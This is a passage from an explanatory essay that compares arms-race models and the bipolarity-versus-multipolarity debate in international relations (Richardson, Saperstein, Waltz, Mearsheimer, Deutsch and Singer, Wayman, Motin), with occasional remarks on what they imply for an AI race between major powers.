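The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that military technologies with *increasing returns to scale*, where each extra unit of effort yields more than the last, should end the Richardson approach. Smith explains that such technologies strengthen whoever already dominates and push weaker parties towards different weapons. They can also create more than one equilibrium, so an agreement might move rivals from high to low levels of arming. If AI capabilities also have increasing returns, the fatigue term that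 restrains the rivals in Richardson's model may be weak for the leaders, at least until they run short of money, chips or electricity.

### Saperstein's three-power model

Richardson's equations are linear, so doubling a rival's arms doubles the reaction to them. The physicist Alvin Saperstein used nonlinear equations, in which the reaction can be out of proportion to its cause. Scheffran describes a model Saperstein published in 1984, in which two countries decide each year what fraction of their available resources to spend on arms. The equations are quadratic, and for some values they produce *chaos*, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome even though nothing in the model is random.

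A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two identical countries each set next year's spending at r × z × (1 − z), where z is the share of resources the rival is spending this year and r is how strongly each country reacts. The factor 1 − z represents the limit on what a country can afford. The table shows their spending from two nearly equal starting points, first with a moderate reaction and then with a strong one.

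| Year | r = 2.5, starting at 20% | r = 2.5, starting at 21% | r = 4, starting at 20% | r = 4, starting at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% | 64% | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% | 92% | 89% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 29% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 59% | 21% |

With the moderate reaction, the initial difference disappears and both countries settle at 60%. With the strong reaction, a difference of one percentage point grows to 38 points by the fifth year, so anyone who measured the starting point slightly wrong could not have predicted where spending would end up.

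*The "Long Peace"* (Saperstein, 1991) applied this kind of reasoning to the number of powers. The United States and the Soviet Union had been enemies for 45 years without a major war between them, and one common explanation was that a world with two main powers is inherently more stable. It mattered whether this was right, because both countries were by then losing ground relative to the rest of the world.

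The model starts with competition between two powers. Continuously varying a number called the *coupling parameter* turns this into a three-power competition. Saperstein interpreted the results by analogy with fluid flow. Smooth, predictable flow represents cold war, and turbulent, unpredictable flow represents hot war. He asked how much room there is for smooth competition as the third power becomes more involved.

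As the modeled system became more complex, competition stayed predictable in a narrower range of conditions. Saperstein concluded that the model gave some support to the belief that three powers are inherently less stable than two, the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer expected. In *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, Saperstein (1994) returned to the comparison with another simple model not based on data, again using chaos to represent unstable crises in which war might break out.

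How much this weakens Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on the third power's relations with the other two. In Saperstein's model the third power is a competitor, which Richardson's equations already suggest would cause trouble. A third power that occupied the other two with peaceful business would be a different case. The model is a fair test of the multipolar argument as people often state it, that a world with more powers is safer whatever their relations, but a weaker test of the claim that powers with mixed relations are safer.

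Chaos is also a doubtful proxy for war. Siegfried Grossmann and Gottfried Mayer-Kress, who studied chaotic arms races in 1989, thought it wrong to equate the two as long as the chaos stays within bounds. Scheffran quotes their view that "the really dangerous case is instability", in which arms keep growing. In the example above, the strong reaction makes spending swing widely, but spending never exceeds 100% and often falls.

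Unpredictable spending could still frighten a government into a mistake, and divided attention may make this either more or less likely. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress listed hectic responses and delays in processing information among the causes of chaos. Governments with several powers to watch might respond less hectically to any one of them, but they might also take longer to notice what that power is doing.

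## Why did Waltz think two powers were safer?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz preferred a world of two powers to a world of many. A main reason was that, among many powers, a government might be slow to notice what another was doing and fail to stop it in time. Waltz made this case in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), a few months after Deutsch and Singer's article appeared, and later built it into a general theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

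Waltz's theory starts from *anarchy*, meaning that no authority above the states has a monopoly of legitimate force. Each state must provide for its own safety, and whatever makes one state safer tends to worry its neighbours. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a short restatement from 1988, Waltz argued that this is enough to explain why wars keep happening, even if no state wants more than security. Anarchy doesn't explain why wars are more frequent at some times than at others, so for that he looked to the number of great powers.

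### Two powers that can't look away

In the 1964 article, Waltz wrote that a two-power world has no peripheries. Each power tends to see the other's gain as its own loss, so trouble anywhere gets a response. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could call the crisis over Czechoslovakia a quarrel among people the British knew nothing about. President Truman couldn't say that of the Koreans in 1950 because, Waltz wrote, "we had to know about them or quickly find out."

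With five great powers, states are less sure who threatens whom and who should respond. An ambitious state can try to push each issue as far as possible without frightening the others into uniting. Waltz thought that Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and Hitler had both hoped the other powers would not unite against them. With two powers, neither can hope that another state will resist its rival for it.

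The two powers also depend mainly on their own strength. The United States "lost" China to communism in 1949, and the Soviet Union lost it as an ally about a decade later, but neither loss upset the balance between them. A leader that can manage without its allies can also restrain them. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the attack and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, and Britain soon gave way. Washington could do this because its allies needed American protection far more than it needed them. In 1914, by contrast, Germany had felt unable to abandon Austria-Hungary.

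This kind of control could also harm small states. During the Suez crisis, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, whose new government was trying to leave the Soviet alliance. The superpowers stayed at peace with each other, but Hungary lost its independence.

Waltz was less troubled by crises than most people were. A crisis occurs because one state resists a change that another is trying to make, so he worried more when ambitions conflicted and no crisis followed. He had in mind a series of moves and responses. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, an American promise to help governments under such pressure. Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to American aid for Western Europe and then to the Atlantic alliance, and Moscow answered with organisations of its own. Waltz believed that two inexperienced and impulsive powers had learned from such episodes to be careful when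 it mattered most.

Deutsch and Singer could have used the same chain as an example of a Richardson spiral, in which each side reacts to the other with full attention. The chain shows that the two powers responded promptly, but it is harder to tell whether they were learning caution or were lucky, particularly in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they came close to nuclear war.

### Does less attention calm or confuse?

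Waltz agreed with Deutsch and Singer that a government with many powers to watch gives less attention to each. Deutsch and Singer expected neglected quarrels to stay small, but Waltz expected governments to misjudge them, and thought that under anarchy inattention often leads to bloodshed.

Both arguments can be right, because wars start in different ways. Two governments that mainly want security may frighten each other into arming and then fighting. Divided attention helps prevent this by weakening each side's reaction. But a war may also start because a government that wants to expand believes nobody will stop it. Divided attention makes this more likely, because the states that should be warning it are focused elsewhere. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the states are frightened and how many are ambitious, which we can't learn by counting the powers.

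Waltz conceded a good deal about the first kind of war. He wrote that great powers are prone to miscalculation in a multipolar world and to overreaction in a bipolar one. He judged miscalculation the greater evil because it is more likely to end in a war between the great powers, whereas overreaction costs at worst "only money for unnecessary arms and possibly the fighting of limited wars". So Waltz and his opponents largely agree that two powers facing each other will arm too much, but they disagree about how often this leads to a great war.

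The "limited wars" that Waltz counts as a lesser harm include Korea and Vietnam, which killed millions of people without becoming direct wars between the superpowers. His concession about overreaction matters even more for AI racing, where overreaction is itself the harm. His reasons for thinking two powers will avoid war offer little reassurance if both governments cut corners on safety because each overestimates the other's progress.

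The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that either arrangement is safer in all circumstances. He noticed that Waltz's two powers have reason both to ignore small countries on the periphery and to overreact to events there. Losing one of these countries wouldn't tip the balance between the two powers, but they may fight over it anyway because each watches the other everywhere. Waltz thought American leaders should have treated Vietnam as too small to matter, but they sent half a million troops there.

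### Ties as things to quarrel over

Waltz objected to cross-cutting ties because he thought states that have more dealings with each other have more to argue about. Great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and a country the size of a continent finds more of what it needs at home. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were less involved in each other's economies than any earlier great powers had been, so they had less to argue about and could leave each other alone if they wished.

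This challenges Deutsch and Singer's tie mechanism, in which shared business gives both sides something to lose. Trade can create both conflict and a reason to avoid it. If one country buys most of its oil from another, they can fight over the price, but both suffer if the trade stops. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the buyer could seize the oil, or find another supplier more easily than the seller could find another customer.

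The objection also fits awkwardly with the rest of Waltz's case, because two powers that respond to every event in the world aren't leaving each other alone, however little they trade. And it applies poorly to the United States and China, which trade with each other far more than the Cold War rivals ever did.

Waltz also argued that a government's policy becomes rigid when allies are free to leave, because it has to keep its present partners satisfied and avoid offending possible new ones. This is difficult because states usually ally out of fear of the same third state, and they disagree once they have to decide what they want. In a two-power world, he argued, alignments are rigid, but the two leading powers can change policy more easily because they don't need their allies' approval.

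The need to please possible partners can restrain a state, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but it can also make a state more aggressive. Suppose A would like to threaten B but may need C's help next year. If C wants to avoid conflict, A will probably hold back. But if C has its own claims against B, A may have to become more aggressive to win C over. The tie between A and C is equally valuable in both cases, so we can't predict the result by counting ties.

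John Mearsheimer, another American advocate of the two-power case, added in *Back to the Future* (1990) that shifting partners make it harder to learn how much a rival will tolerate. He compared these limits to rules of the road. Two lasting opponents discover over time how far each can push. In a multipolar system, an enemy may become a friend and a neutral may become an enemy before the rules are settled, so a government can push too far without meaning to. This is a drawback of the same shifts that stop hostility from building up in any one pair. The danger should be smaller if the issues and partners change slowly, or if all the powers accept some common rules, as Mearsheimer allows they sometimes do.

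### More pairs, more wars?

Mearsheimer also used the pair count against Deutsch and Singer, treating each pair of states as a possible war. A multipolar system has more pairs of great powers, more pairs of a great power and a small one, and more small states free to fight each other. He concluded that, other things being equal, war is more likely in such a system.

Deutsch and Singer argue that other things are not equal, because each pair should become less dangerous as the number of powers grows. Their disagreement with Mearsheimer can therefore be framed as whether the risk for each pair falls faster than the number of pairs rises. Going from two powers to three triples the number of pairs, so the expected number of wars falls only if the risk for each pair drops to less than a third of what it was.

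The average share of attention per rival falls by only half. The table gives the expected number of wars between powers under three assumptions, with the two-power world set to 1.

| Independent powers | Risk per pair stays the same | Risk per pair is proportional to attention | Risk per pair is proportional to attention squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
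| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 0.60 |

The first column of results is Mearsheimer's case. In the second, each pair becomes safer, but the number of pairs grows faster than the risk per pair falls. The larger system is safer only in the third, where halving attention cuts the risk to a quarter. Deutsch and Singer's threshold is a more extreme version of the third assumption, since a quarrel that gets less than the minimum attention carries almost no risk of war. Nobody has measured how steeply the risk of war falls with attention, so the arithmetic doesn't favour either side. It does show that making each relationship less tense doesn't necessarily make the system safer.

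The table also counts all wars equally. If two of five powers fight, the other three may stay out, but a war between the only two powers involves the whole system. Mearsheimer accepts that wars involving at most one great power are likely to be less devastating, but warns that local wars tend to spread.

### Unequal power and failed coalitions

The pair count treats all independent powers as equal, and much of Mearsheimer's case concerns what happens when they are not. Two states can gang up on a third, or a strong state can bully a weak one. The other powers should in principle combine to stop this, but each may leave the work to the others or wait for its rivals to exhaust themselves, and some will assume that they are not the next target. Even when all of them want a coalition, it takes time to form, and an aggressor may attack before then. In a system of exactly three powers, if two combine,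 the third has no other great power to turn to. Hunter's three-country arms race kept escalating for a similar reason.

With only two great powers, there is no third for them to combine against. If one falls behind, it has to catch up by building its own strength, which Mearsheimer, following Waltz, thought more reliable than finding allies. He therefore expected power to stay more equal in bipolar systems, and he thought the gap between the strongest state and its nearest competitor mattered more for peace than any other gap. He attributed two long periods without a major war in Europe, 1815 to 1853 and 1871 to 1914, mainly to rough equality among the powers. His explanation implies that a multipolar system can also be peaceful for decades when no state is close to dominating it.

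Bystanders can also discourage a war. If A and B fight to exhaustion while C watches, C ends up stronger than both, so A and B each have a reason not to start. In a two-power world, the winner has nobody to fear afterwards, and a power that expects to fall behind may be tempted to strike while it can still win. Mearsheimer describes the bystander's waiting only as a weakness of coalitions, but it should also deter some of the wars a coalition would have to stop.

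Unequal power and failed coalitions are causes of war that the 1964 article largely leaves out of its calculations, and they could outweigh the causes it includes. A state with many partners and little attention to spare for its neighbour may still attack because the neighbour is weak and nobody will help it. Neither cause shows that Deutsch and Singer's mechanisms don't work.

### Rosecrance's mixed order

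Richard Rosecrance (1966) thought both sides had described real dangers. In *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, he agreed with Waltz that a bipolar world has no peripheries, but counted this as a fault. With no outside regions to expand into and no neutrals to court, every dispute becomes part of the two powers' contest. He expected frequent crises, two leaders willing to go to the brink, and no possibility of *détente*, a lasting easing of tension. Events went against his last prediction within a few years, when the United States and the Soviet Union, still the only two poles, signed arms-control agreements in the early 1970s.

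Rosecrance, like some other scholars of the 1960s, expected a multipolar world to have fewer arms races but more conflicts, because more states would have clashing interests. But he thought these conflicts would be less intense, since few would clearly change the overall distribution of power. On this view, the choice was between rare, very dangerous confrontations and frequent, smaller ones.

Rosecrance proposed combining bipolarity and multipolarity in a "bi-multipolar" order. The two leading powers would share an interest in controlling conflicts elsewhere. Several other states would be independent enough to mediate between the leaders and act as buffers. Conflict would continue within both groups, but each group would limit the other's.

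Rosecrance's proposal avoids the worst case in Mearsheimer's count of pairs, because the additional states are not all equals who might fight a great war. Its weakness is that the two leading powers must cooperate in managing other states' wars while competing for the loyalty of the same states, and must tolerate independence in countries they could pressure into compliance. In AI, a few middle powers between the United States and China would resemble Rosecrance's order more than a world of five or six equal poles.

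### Was it the bomb?

The best evidence for the two-power view is the *long peace*, the absence of war between the great powers during the Cold War. Mearsheimer notes that two world wars killed about 50 million Europeans, while the two conflicts in Europe from 1945 to 1990 killed perhaps 15,000. But he gives three causes for the peace: there were only two great powers, they were roughly equal, and both had large nuclear arsenals. He doesn't claim to know how much each cause contributed.

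Nuclear weapons could have kept the peace whatever the number of powers. If each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can expect to gain from a war. Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer, and in *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990) he called them "a tremendous force for peace". This view is in tension with his preference for two powers. Much of the danger he saw in larger numbers comes from misjudging the strength of coalitions, but a government facing an opponent that can destroy its cities has much less need to know how many tank divisions the opponent's allies would send.

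A decade after the Cold War, Waltz (2000) still held that uncertainty about states' relative strength multiplies as the number of states grows. He also still treated new weapons and changes in polarity as separate developments. Both were large, he wrote, but neither had changed the basic nature of international politics.

The effects of bipolarity and nuclear weapons are very hard to separate because the two arrived almost together. Before 1945, European politics had always been multipolar, and no country had nuclear weapons. The Second World War left two superpowers, and both had the bomb by 1949. The years since 1991 slightly favour the nuclear explanation, because the Soviet Union's collapse ended the two-power system but left the weapons in place, and the nuclear great powers have still not fought a full-scale war against each other. But three and a half decades is not a long gap between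 great wars, since Europe's main powers were at peace with each other for 43 years before 1914.

If nuclear weapons were the main reason the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war, Waltz loses his best example, but that doesn't support Deutsch and Singer's argument. They set aside radical changes in weapons, and a peace kept by fear of annihilation isn't evidence of how ties between states or divided attention affect the risk of war.

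Mearsheimer acknowledged that his case "rests chiefly on deduction". Some ancient systems that appear bipolar were warlike, including Athens and Sparta and later Rome and Carthage, but he thought the record too sketchy to settle anything. He predicted that if the superpowers' armies left Central Europe and the Cold War alliances dissolved, Europe would become substantially more violent than it had been since 1945. Europe has seen much more war since he made that prediction, above all in Yugoslavia and Ukraine, but NATO survived and American troops stayed, so his conditions were only half met. On the narrower question of American interests, the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) found little evidence that multipolarity is worse.

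### How much of the quarrel is about words?

Waltz and Mearsheimer count great powers by their strength. Deutsch and Singer count independent actors, so their total also rises when blocs loosen. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, Deutsch and Singer could call the world more multipolar, but Waltz considered it as bipolar as before.

Some of their claims are therefore compatible. In a world with two poles and loose blocs, the leaders would be self-reliant, as Waltz wanted, and states would have independent partners, as Deutsch and Singer wanted. Several poles locked into two hostile blocs would be bad on both accounts, because the blocs remove cross-cutting ties and their leaders depend on their allies. Europe was close to this position in 1914, so it is a poor example of what Deutsch and Singer recommended, although Waltz used it against multipolarity in general.

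From this distinction, Wayman predicted that the number of poles would mainly affect how large a war becomes, because self-reliant leaders can keep an ally's quarrel from spreading. Bloc division would mainly affect how much war there is, because it removes intermediaries and cross-cutting ties. On this reading, Waltz and his opponents were answering different questions. But Wayman's first prediction conflicts with Rosecrance's expectation that conflicts in a multipolar world would be smaller.

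The long war between Athens and Sparta can count as evidence against either bipolarity or multipolarity, depending on how the terms are defined. Mearsheimer lists the two cities as an apparent example of bipolarity, but Wayman classes them as a multipolar system because each relied on a coalition for its security.

"Stability" is also ambiguous. Mearsheimer defines it as the absence of wars and major crises, so by that measure the Berlin blockade made the Cold War less stable. Waltz saw such crises as part of how the two powers kept the peace. In the 1979 book, he called a system stable if it remained anarchic and the number of its leading powers did not change significantly. By that definition, the old European system was very stable, since it stayed multipolar for about three centuries despite its wars.

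Even with the terms clear, Waltz would disagree with Deutsch and Singer about what happens when a third state becomes strong enough to defend itself against either of the first two. Waltz would expect the first two to find their calculations harder, even if the newcomer joined no bloc and traded freely with each of them. Deutsch and Singer would expect them to have less attention to spare for their old quarrel, and a new partner that neither would want to risk offending.

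## What does the record of wars show?

Political scientists have tested Deutsch and Singer's argument against the wars of the past two centuries and a few much older ones. Those who studied the number of great powers and how evenly they shared power reached contradictory results. Studies of how far states had sorted themselves into blocs produced results that fit the argument better, at least for the twentieth century, but those results depend on very few large wars.

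### Is an even balance of power safer?

Singer returned to the subject in 1972 with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. They measured how unequally the major powers shared military and industrial strength between 1820 and 1965, using an index named CON, for concentration:

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

Here N is the number of major powers, s is each power's share of their combined strength, and Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. CON is 0 when all the powers are equally strong and 1 when one power has all the strength.

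*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) reports a finding that an even distribution of power was safer in the nineteenth century and a concentrated one was safer in the twentieth. The first result seems to favour Deutsch and Singer, and the second Waltz. But neither directly tests their disagreement, because CON measures how concentrated power is, not the number of poles.

| Shares of five powers | CON | Share of the top two |
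|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 0 | 40% |
| 40% each for two, about 7% each for the rest | 0.41 | 80% |
| 53% for one, about 12% each for the rest | 0.41 | 65% |

Two states with 40% each produce the same CON score as one state with 53%. A high CON could therefore indicate either Waltz's two-power world or a world with a single dominant state, which he thought was different.

Later researchers disagreed just as much. In Powell's summary, Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found an even distribution of power safer, while Woosang Kim and William Moul found a preponderance safer. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship, and Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found none either. In 1992 Edward Mansfield found that war was most likely when power was moderately concentrated and least likely when it was very even or very concentrated.

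An inverted U might explain why the two centuries differ. If power was fairly even for most of the nineteenth century, concentrating it would have made wars more frequent, and if it was already concentrated for much of the twentieth, concentrating it further would have made them less frequent. The Second World War doesn't fit this well, since Wayman reports that concentration was at one of its two lowest points just before it. But Mansfield studied how often wars begin, and by that measure the Second World War counts as one war, like any other.

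Lee Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, reviewed almost four decades of research on CON. They found the results inconsistent, although a recent book had called CON the most potent single predictor of conflict between states. They also found that the theories linking CON to war tended to be implausible or illogical, but they did not blame the index itself. Singer (1981), in a review of the field titled *Accounting for International War*, had already described the findings on bipolarity as contradictory, with some clear differences between centuries.

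Singer was more confident about pairs of states. Many studies had found that a conflict is more likely to escalate to war when the two sides are about equally strong. This finding is in tension with Mearsheimer's view that rough equality among the great powers kept them at peace, though a balance between two rivals may have different effects from a balance across a whole system.

### Power and the status quo

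Powell offers a reason why the results might conflict. In his model, two states, A and B, bargain over a territory. Each can accept the other's offer, make a new one, or attack, and the winner of a war takes the whole territory. Suppose that each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting, and that each cares only about its expected share. If A has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth 80% − 10% = 70% of the territory to A, so A gains by fighting if it now holds less than 70%.

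| A's present share | A's chance of winning | Who would gain by fighting? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 50% | 80% | A |
| 80% | 80% | Neither |
| 80% | 50% | B |

The risk of war depends on the gap between what each state has and what it could expect to win by fighting. An even balance of power is therefore peaceful when two states hold equal shares of the territory and dangerous when one holds far more. An uneven balance can also be peaceful, provided the stronger state already has most of the territory.

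A state that would gain by fighting need not fight, because its opponent may offer it a better deal. In the model, bargaining can fail only when one side is unsure how willing the other is to use force, and the risk of failure then generally grows with the gap.

If Powell is right, measuring only the distribution of power isn't enough to judge the risk of war, because the same even balance could be safe under one peace settlement and dangerous under another. But his model can't settle the dispute over multipolarity, because it has only two states and leaves out the coalitions that might form against an aggressor.

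### Fewer wars or smaller ones?

Rosecrance expected a multipolar world to have more conflicts but less serious ones. Michael Haas tested ideas like this on a range of historical systems in Europe, Asia and pre-annexation Hawaii, using lists of wars compiled by Richardson and Quincy Wright (*A Study of War*). In *International Subsystems*, he used statistical methods to group measures that tend to rise and fall together. Multipolarity, a large number of members and frequent war fell into the same group. Haas concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars".

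Haas had 68 measures and only a small sample of systems, so some of the measures were likely to correlate by chance. Wayman also objected that Haas seemed to have classified whole systems as "bipolar" or "multipolar" by impression, without making clear whether he was judging the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances.

Wayman's own test treated the two separately. He looked only at the major powers, whose number varied from four to eight between 1815 and 1965, and took readings every five years. He moved three readings to 1913, 1938 and 1946 so that the world wars would not distort them. He then added up the *nation-months* of war in the five years after each reading. Two states that fight each other for six months contribute twelve nation-months.

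He classed power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined strength, and as multipolar otherwise. His results were nearly the reverse of Haas's.

| | Multipolar power | Bipolar power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the years | 34% | 66% |
| Share of the wars | 27% | 73% |
| Proportion of those wars that were large | 75% | 25% |

Wars began slightly less often under multipolar power, but the difference was not significant. Those wars were much more likely to be large than wars under bipolar power, and they included both world wars. Combining the rows shows that power was multipolar in 34% of the years, and large wars that began in those years made up about 20% of all the wars. Power was bipolar in the other 66% of the years, and large wars that began then made up about 18%. A large war was therefore about twice as likely to begin in any given year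 when power was multipolar.

This counts against Deutsch and Singer, who defined stability partly by the risk of large-scale war. It supports Waltz's view that self-reliant leaders can stop an ally's quarrel from spreading.

But Wayman counts many years as bipolar that Waltz considered multipolar. About 99 of the 150 years meet Wayman's definition, and only 20 of those fall in the Cold War. The other 79 or so came before 1945, when Waltz thought Europe was always multipolar. The 50% threshold is low, since the top two of four equal powers hold half of the total, although the top two of eight hold only a quarter. For most of the period, then, Wayman was comparing more and less concentrated versions of a system with several great powers.

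Measuring a war's size in nation-months also biases the result slightly towards his hypothesis. Five powers fighting for a year produce 60 nation-months of war, while two produce 24. A system with more major powers has more states that could join a war, and its top two powers are likely to hold a smaller share of its strength. Wayman found that the relationship held but weakened when he moved the line between large and small wars, or between bipolar and multipolar power.

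The Stimson Center reads the literature in almost the opposite way. It accepts that more wars occur in multipolar periods, but thinks they are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. The disagreement is partly about which wars to include, since Wayman left out civil wars and wars between minor states, and partly about how to classify the periods. The Stimson Center found that three analyses put 1919 in three different categories: unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar.

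Even the measures of power can give odd results. The most widely used index, from the Correlates of War project, is based partly on population and steel production. It shows China overtaking the United States in the 1990s, when American dominance was at its height. A researcher who relied on the index would date the end of American primacy decades earlier than most observers do, and would assign any wars in between to a different kind of system.

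### Systems with three great powers

Deutsch and Singer argue that the third power matters most, because it halves the average share of attention and gives the first two someone else to work with. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) says the modern era has no clear example of a system with exactly three great powers, so he turned to the ancient Mediterranean and early medieval China.

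Motin counted *central wars*, high-intensity wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one.

| Three-power system | Years | Central wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon | 281–202 BC | 4 | 20 years |
| Wei, Shu and Wu in China | AD 214–264 | 3 | 17 years |
| Two northern dynasties and one southern dynasty in China | AD 534–577 | 2 | 22 years |

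Overall, a central war broke out every 19 years in three-power systems. Motin compares this with one every 39 years in multipolar Europe between 1556 and 1945, and one every 35 years in six bipolar systems that together lasted 1,015 years. Central wars therefore appear to be about twice as frequent with three powers as with either two or many.

Like Mearsheimer, Motin blames the risk that two powers will combine against the third. The two weaker powers usually sided against the strongest. When one power began to collapse, the others rushed to seize its territory before their rival could. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. Motin suggests this is because the second-strongest had the best chance of replacing the strongest and could expect the weakest not to help the strongest win.

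Some theorists had expected the reverse. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that three roughly equal powers should be safe, because if A attacked B, C would always come to B's rescue to stop A from absorbing it. The powers in Motin's three systems were unequal, so these cases don't directly refute Wagner, but they suggest that a rescue is less certain when the powers differ in strength and the third might prefer a share of the spoils.

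Motin chose the three cases because they differed in geography, culture, technology and political regime, but in each case the powers were successors to a larger empire and hoped to put it back together. The kings of Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire all wanted to restore Alexander's empire, and the Chinese rulers each wanted to reunite China under their own rule. States that each want to rule the whole system would probably fight often, however many of them there were.

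Nine wars are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If central wars broke out at random, with the same chance every year, nine in 174 years would be consistent with a true average anywhere from one every 10 years to one every 42. That range includes Motin's averages for both bipolar and multipolar systems. The count also depends on judgement, since Motin says the fighting between Wei, Shu and Wu was so constant that the whole period could be treated as a single conflict.

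The comparison between two powers and many gives Deutsch and Singer's argument some support. Motin's figures of 35 and 39 years are nearly the same, but he notes that a larger dataset gives one central war every 31 years in bipolar systems and one every 85 in multipolar ones. If those figures are right, a third power may make war more likely even though a fourth, fifth and sixth make it less likely. Deutsch and Singer's formulas don't predict this pattern, because they show the largest gain from the third power. The pattern makes more sense if peace depends on a threatened state having more than one possible ally.

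### Do blocs make war more likely?

Deutsch and Singer's tie mechanism depends on states being free to work with one another, so the pattern of alliances should test it better than the distribution of strength does. Bueno de Mesquita tested it in 1975 by counting interaction opportunities between clusters of allied states. In the twentieth century, more opportunities went with more war, the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer predicted. The number of opportunities correlated at 0.32 with the amount of war in the next five years, and the increase in opportunities over the previous five years correlated at 0.52.

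Wayman thought the problem was the count itself, which gave the cluster of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. It also ranked the 1950s among the four decades with the most alliance multipolarity, although by Wayman's measure the major powers were then more divided into two blocs than at any time since the Napoleonic Wars.

The growing number of states also makes the record harder to interpret. The world had fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and 180 form 16,110. More states tend to mean more alliance clusters and more possible wars, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other.

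Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich later adjusted Bueno de Mesquita's data to count only the clusters that included a major power, plus any major powers outside a cluster. According to Wayman, their results supported the view that the number of independent actors alone may not matter much.

Bueno de Mesquita's later work, *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), is more favourable to Deutsch and Singer. He looked separately at the number of poles, how distinct they were, and how *tight* they were, meaning how closely the members of each were bound together. He found no support for the usual theories about polarity. But in the twentieth century, increases in tightness were closely linked to how often wars occurred and how long they lasted. He reasoned that a changing system makes leaders more uncertain than any particular arrangement of powers does.

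Michael Wallace's *Alliance Polarization, Cross-Cutting, and International War* (1973) reported more war at very high and very low levels of polarisation than at moderate levels. Some division into blocs may therefore be safer than none, plausibly because states with no commitments have nobody to restrain or protect them. Rigid blocs may be dangerous because they leave states with nobody to talk to on the other side.

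### Wayman's two centuries

To measure blocs among the major powers, Wayman counted each group of mutual defence partners as one pole and each unattached power as one pole too. He then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. Five powers with no blocs score 5/5, or 1. If they form a bloc of three and a bloc of two, they score 2/5, or 0.4.

This score, which measures how far the great powers had formed blocs, had almost no relationship to how concentrated power was. Between 1815 and 1965, its correlation was 0.12 with CON and 0.01 with the share of strength held by the top two powers. Any study that sorts whole periods into "bipolar" and "multipolar" is therefore likely to mix bloc formation with the concentration of power.

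The link may be stronger at certain times. David Rapkin, William Thompson and Jon Christopherson found that the two went together during the Cold War. Wayman suggests that power may have to be extremely concentrated before smaller states gather around the leading powers, or that ideology was driving the alliances of the 1950s anyway.

The twentieth-century record of blocs fits Deutsch and Singer's argument. Wayman compared the change in his score between readings with the change in the amount of war that followed each reading. The correlation was −0.56, so when the major powers moved away from blocs, the amount of war tended to fall. This correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation in the change in war (0.56² = 0.31), so most of that variation has other causes.

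In the nineteenth century, moves away from blocs tended to be followed by more war over the next five years (a correlation of 0.31), whereas in the twentieth they tended to be followed by less (−0.48). In 1968, Singer and Melvin Small had found a similar difference between the centuries using other measures of alliances, so the difference is unlikely to be due only to an oddity in Wayman's score.

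Wayman suspected that hostility caused both the loosening of blocs and the wars that followed in the nineteenth century. A government that expected trouble might leave its bloc to keep its options open and look for new partners. If war then broke out, the loosening would seem to have caused it, even if the alliances themselves had a calming influence. He could not test this because he had no measure of hostility for the period.

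The score also falls whether powers form two hostile camps or one large friendly group, a flaw that matters most for the early nineteenth century. In 1820 most of the great powers belonged to the Holy Alliance, and Wayman accepts that their low score reflected a single group. As that group broke up over the next decades, the score would have risen while the powers became less friendly. A rising score before some wars would therefore have reflected the breakup of a friendly group rather than powers leaving opposing blocs.

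Wallace's curve suggests another possibility. If bloc division was low for much of the nineteenth century, loosening blocs further would have moved the system towards the dangerous end of the curve, where no state has commitments. In the more divided twentieth century, it would have moved the system towards the safer middle. Deutsch and Singer's advice to loosen blocs would then be sound only when blocs are tight, which was the situation they were writing about.

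Wayman concluded that the safest combination in the twentieth century was bipolar power with loose alignments. He recommended that governments encourage political diversity and several centres of alliance, while discouraging large transfers of weapons technology that might create new military poles. This is consistent with Deutsch and Singer's argument that existing states should become more independent, but not with the idea that it is necessarily good for more of them to become as powerful as the leaders.

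### Do ties predict peace?

Defence pacts are a poor measure of cross-cutting ties because they show whom a state has promised to help, but not whom it trades with or needs on other matters. Britain, for example, had no defence pact with France in 1914 but still fought beside it. Trade is a more direct measure. Wayman describes an early study, published by Michael Huelshof and Lars Soltvedt in 1981, that found no significant relationship between trade and military disputes or war from 1950 to 1976. They considered both how much countries traded and how easily each could do without the other's goods.

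Network methods have since let researchers study more than one pair of states at a time. Maoz, who had found no link between the distribution of power and war, used them in *Network Polarization, Network Interdependence, and International Conflict* (2006) to study ties among states from 1816 to 2002. There was more conflict when these networks were more polarised, and generally less when they were more interdependent.

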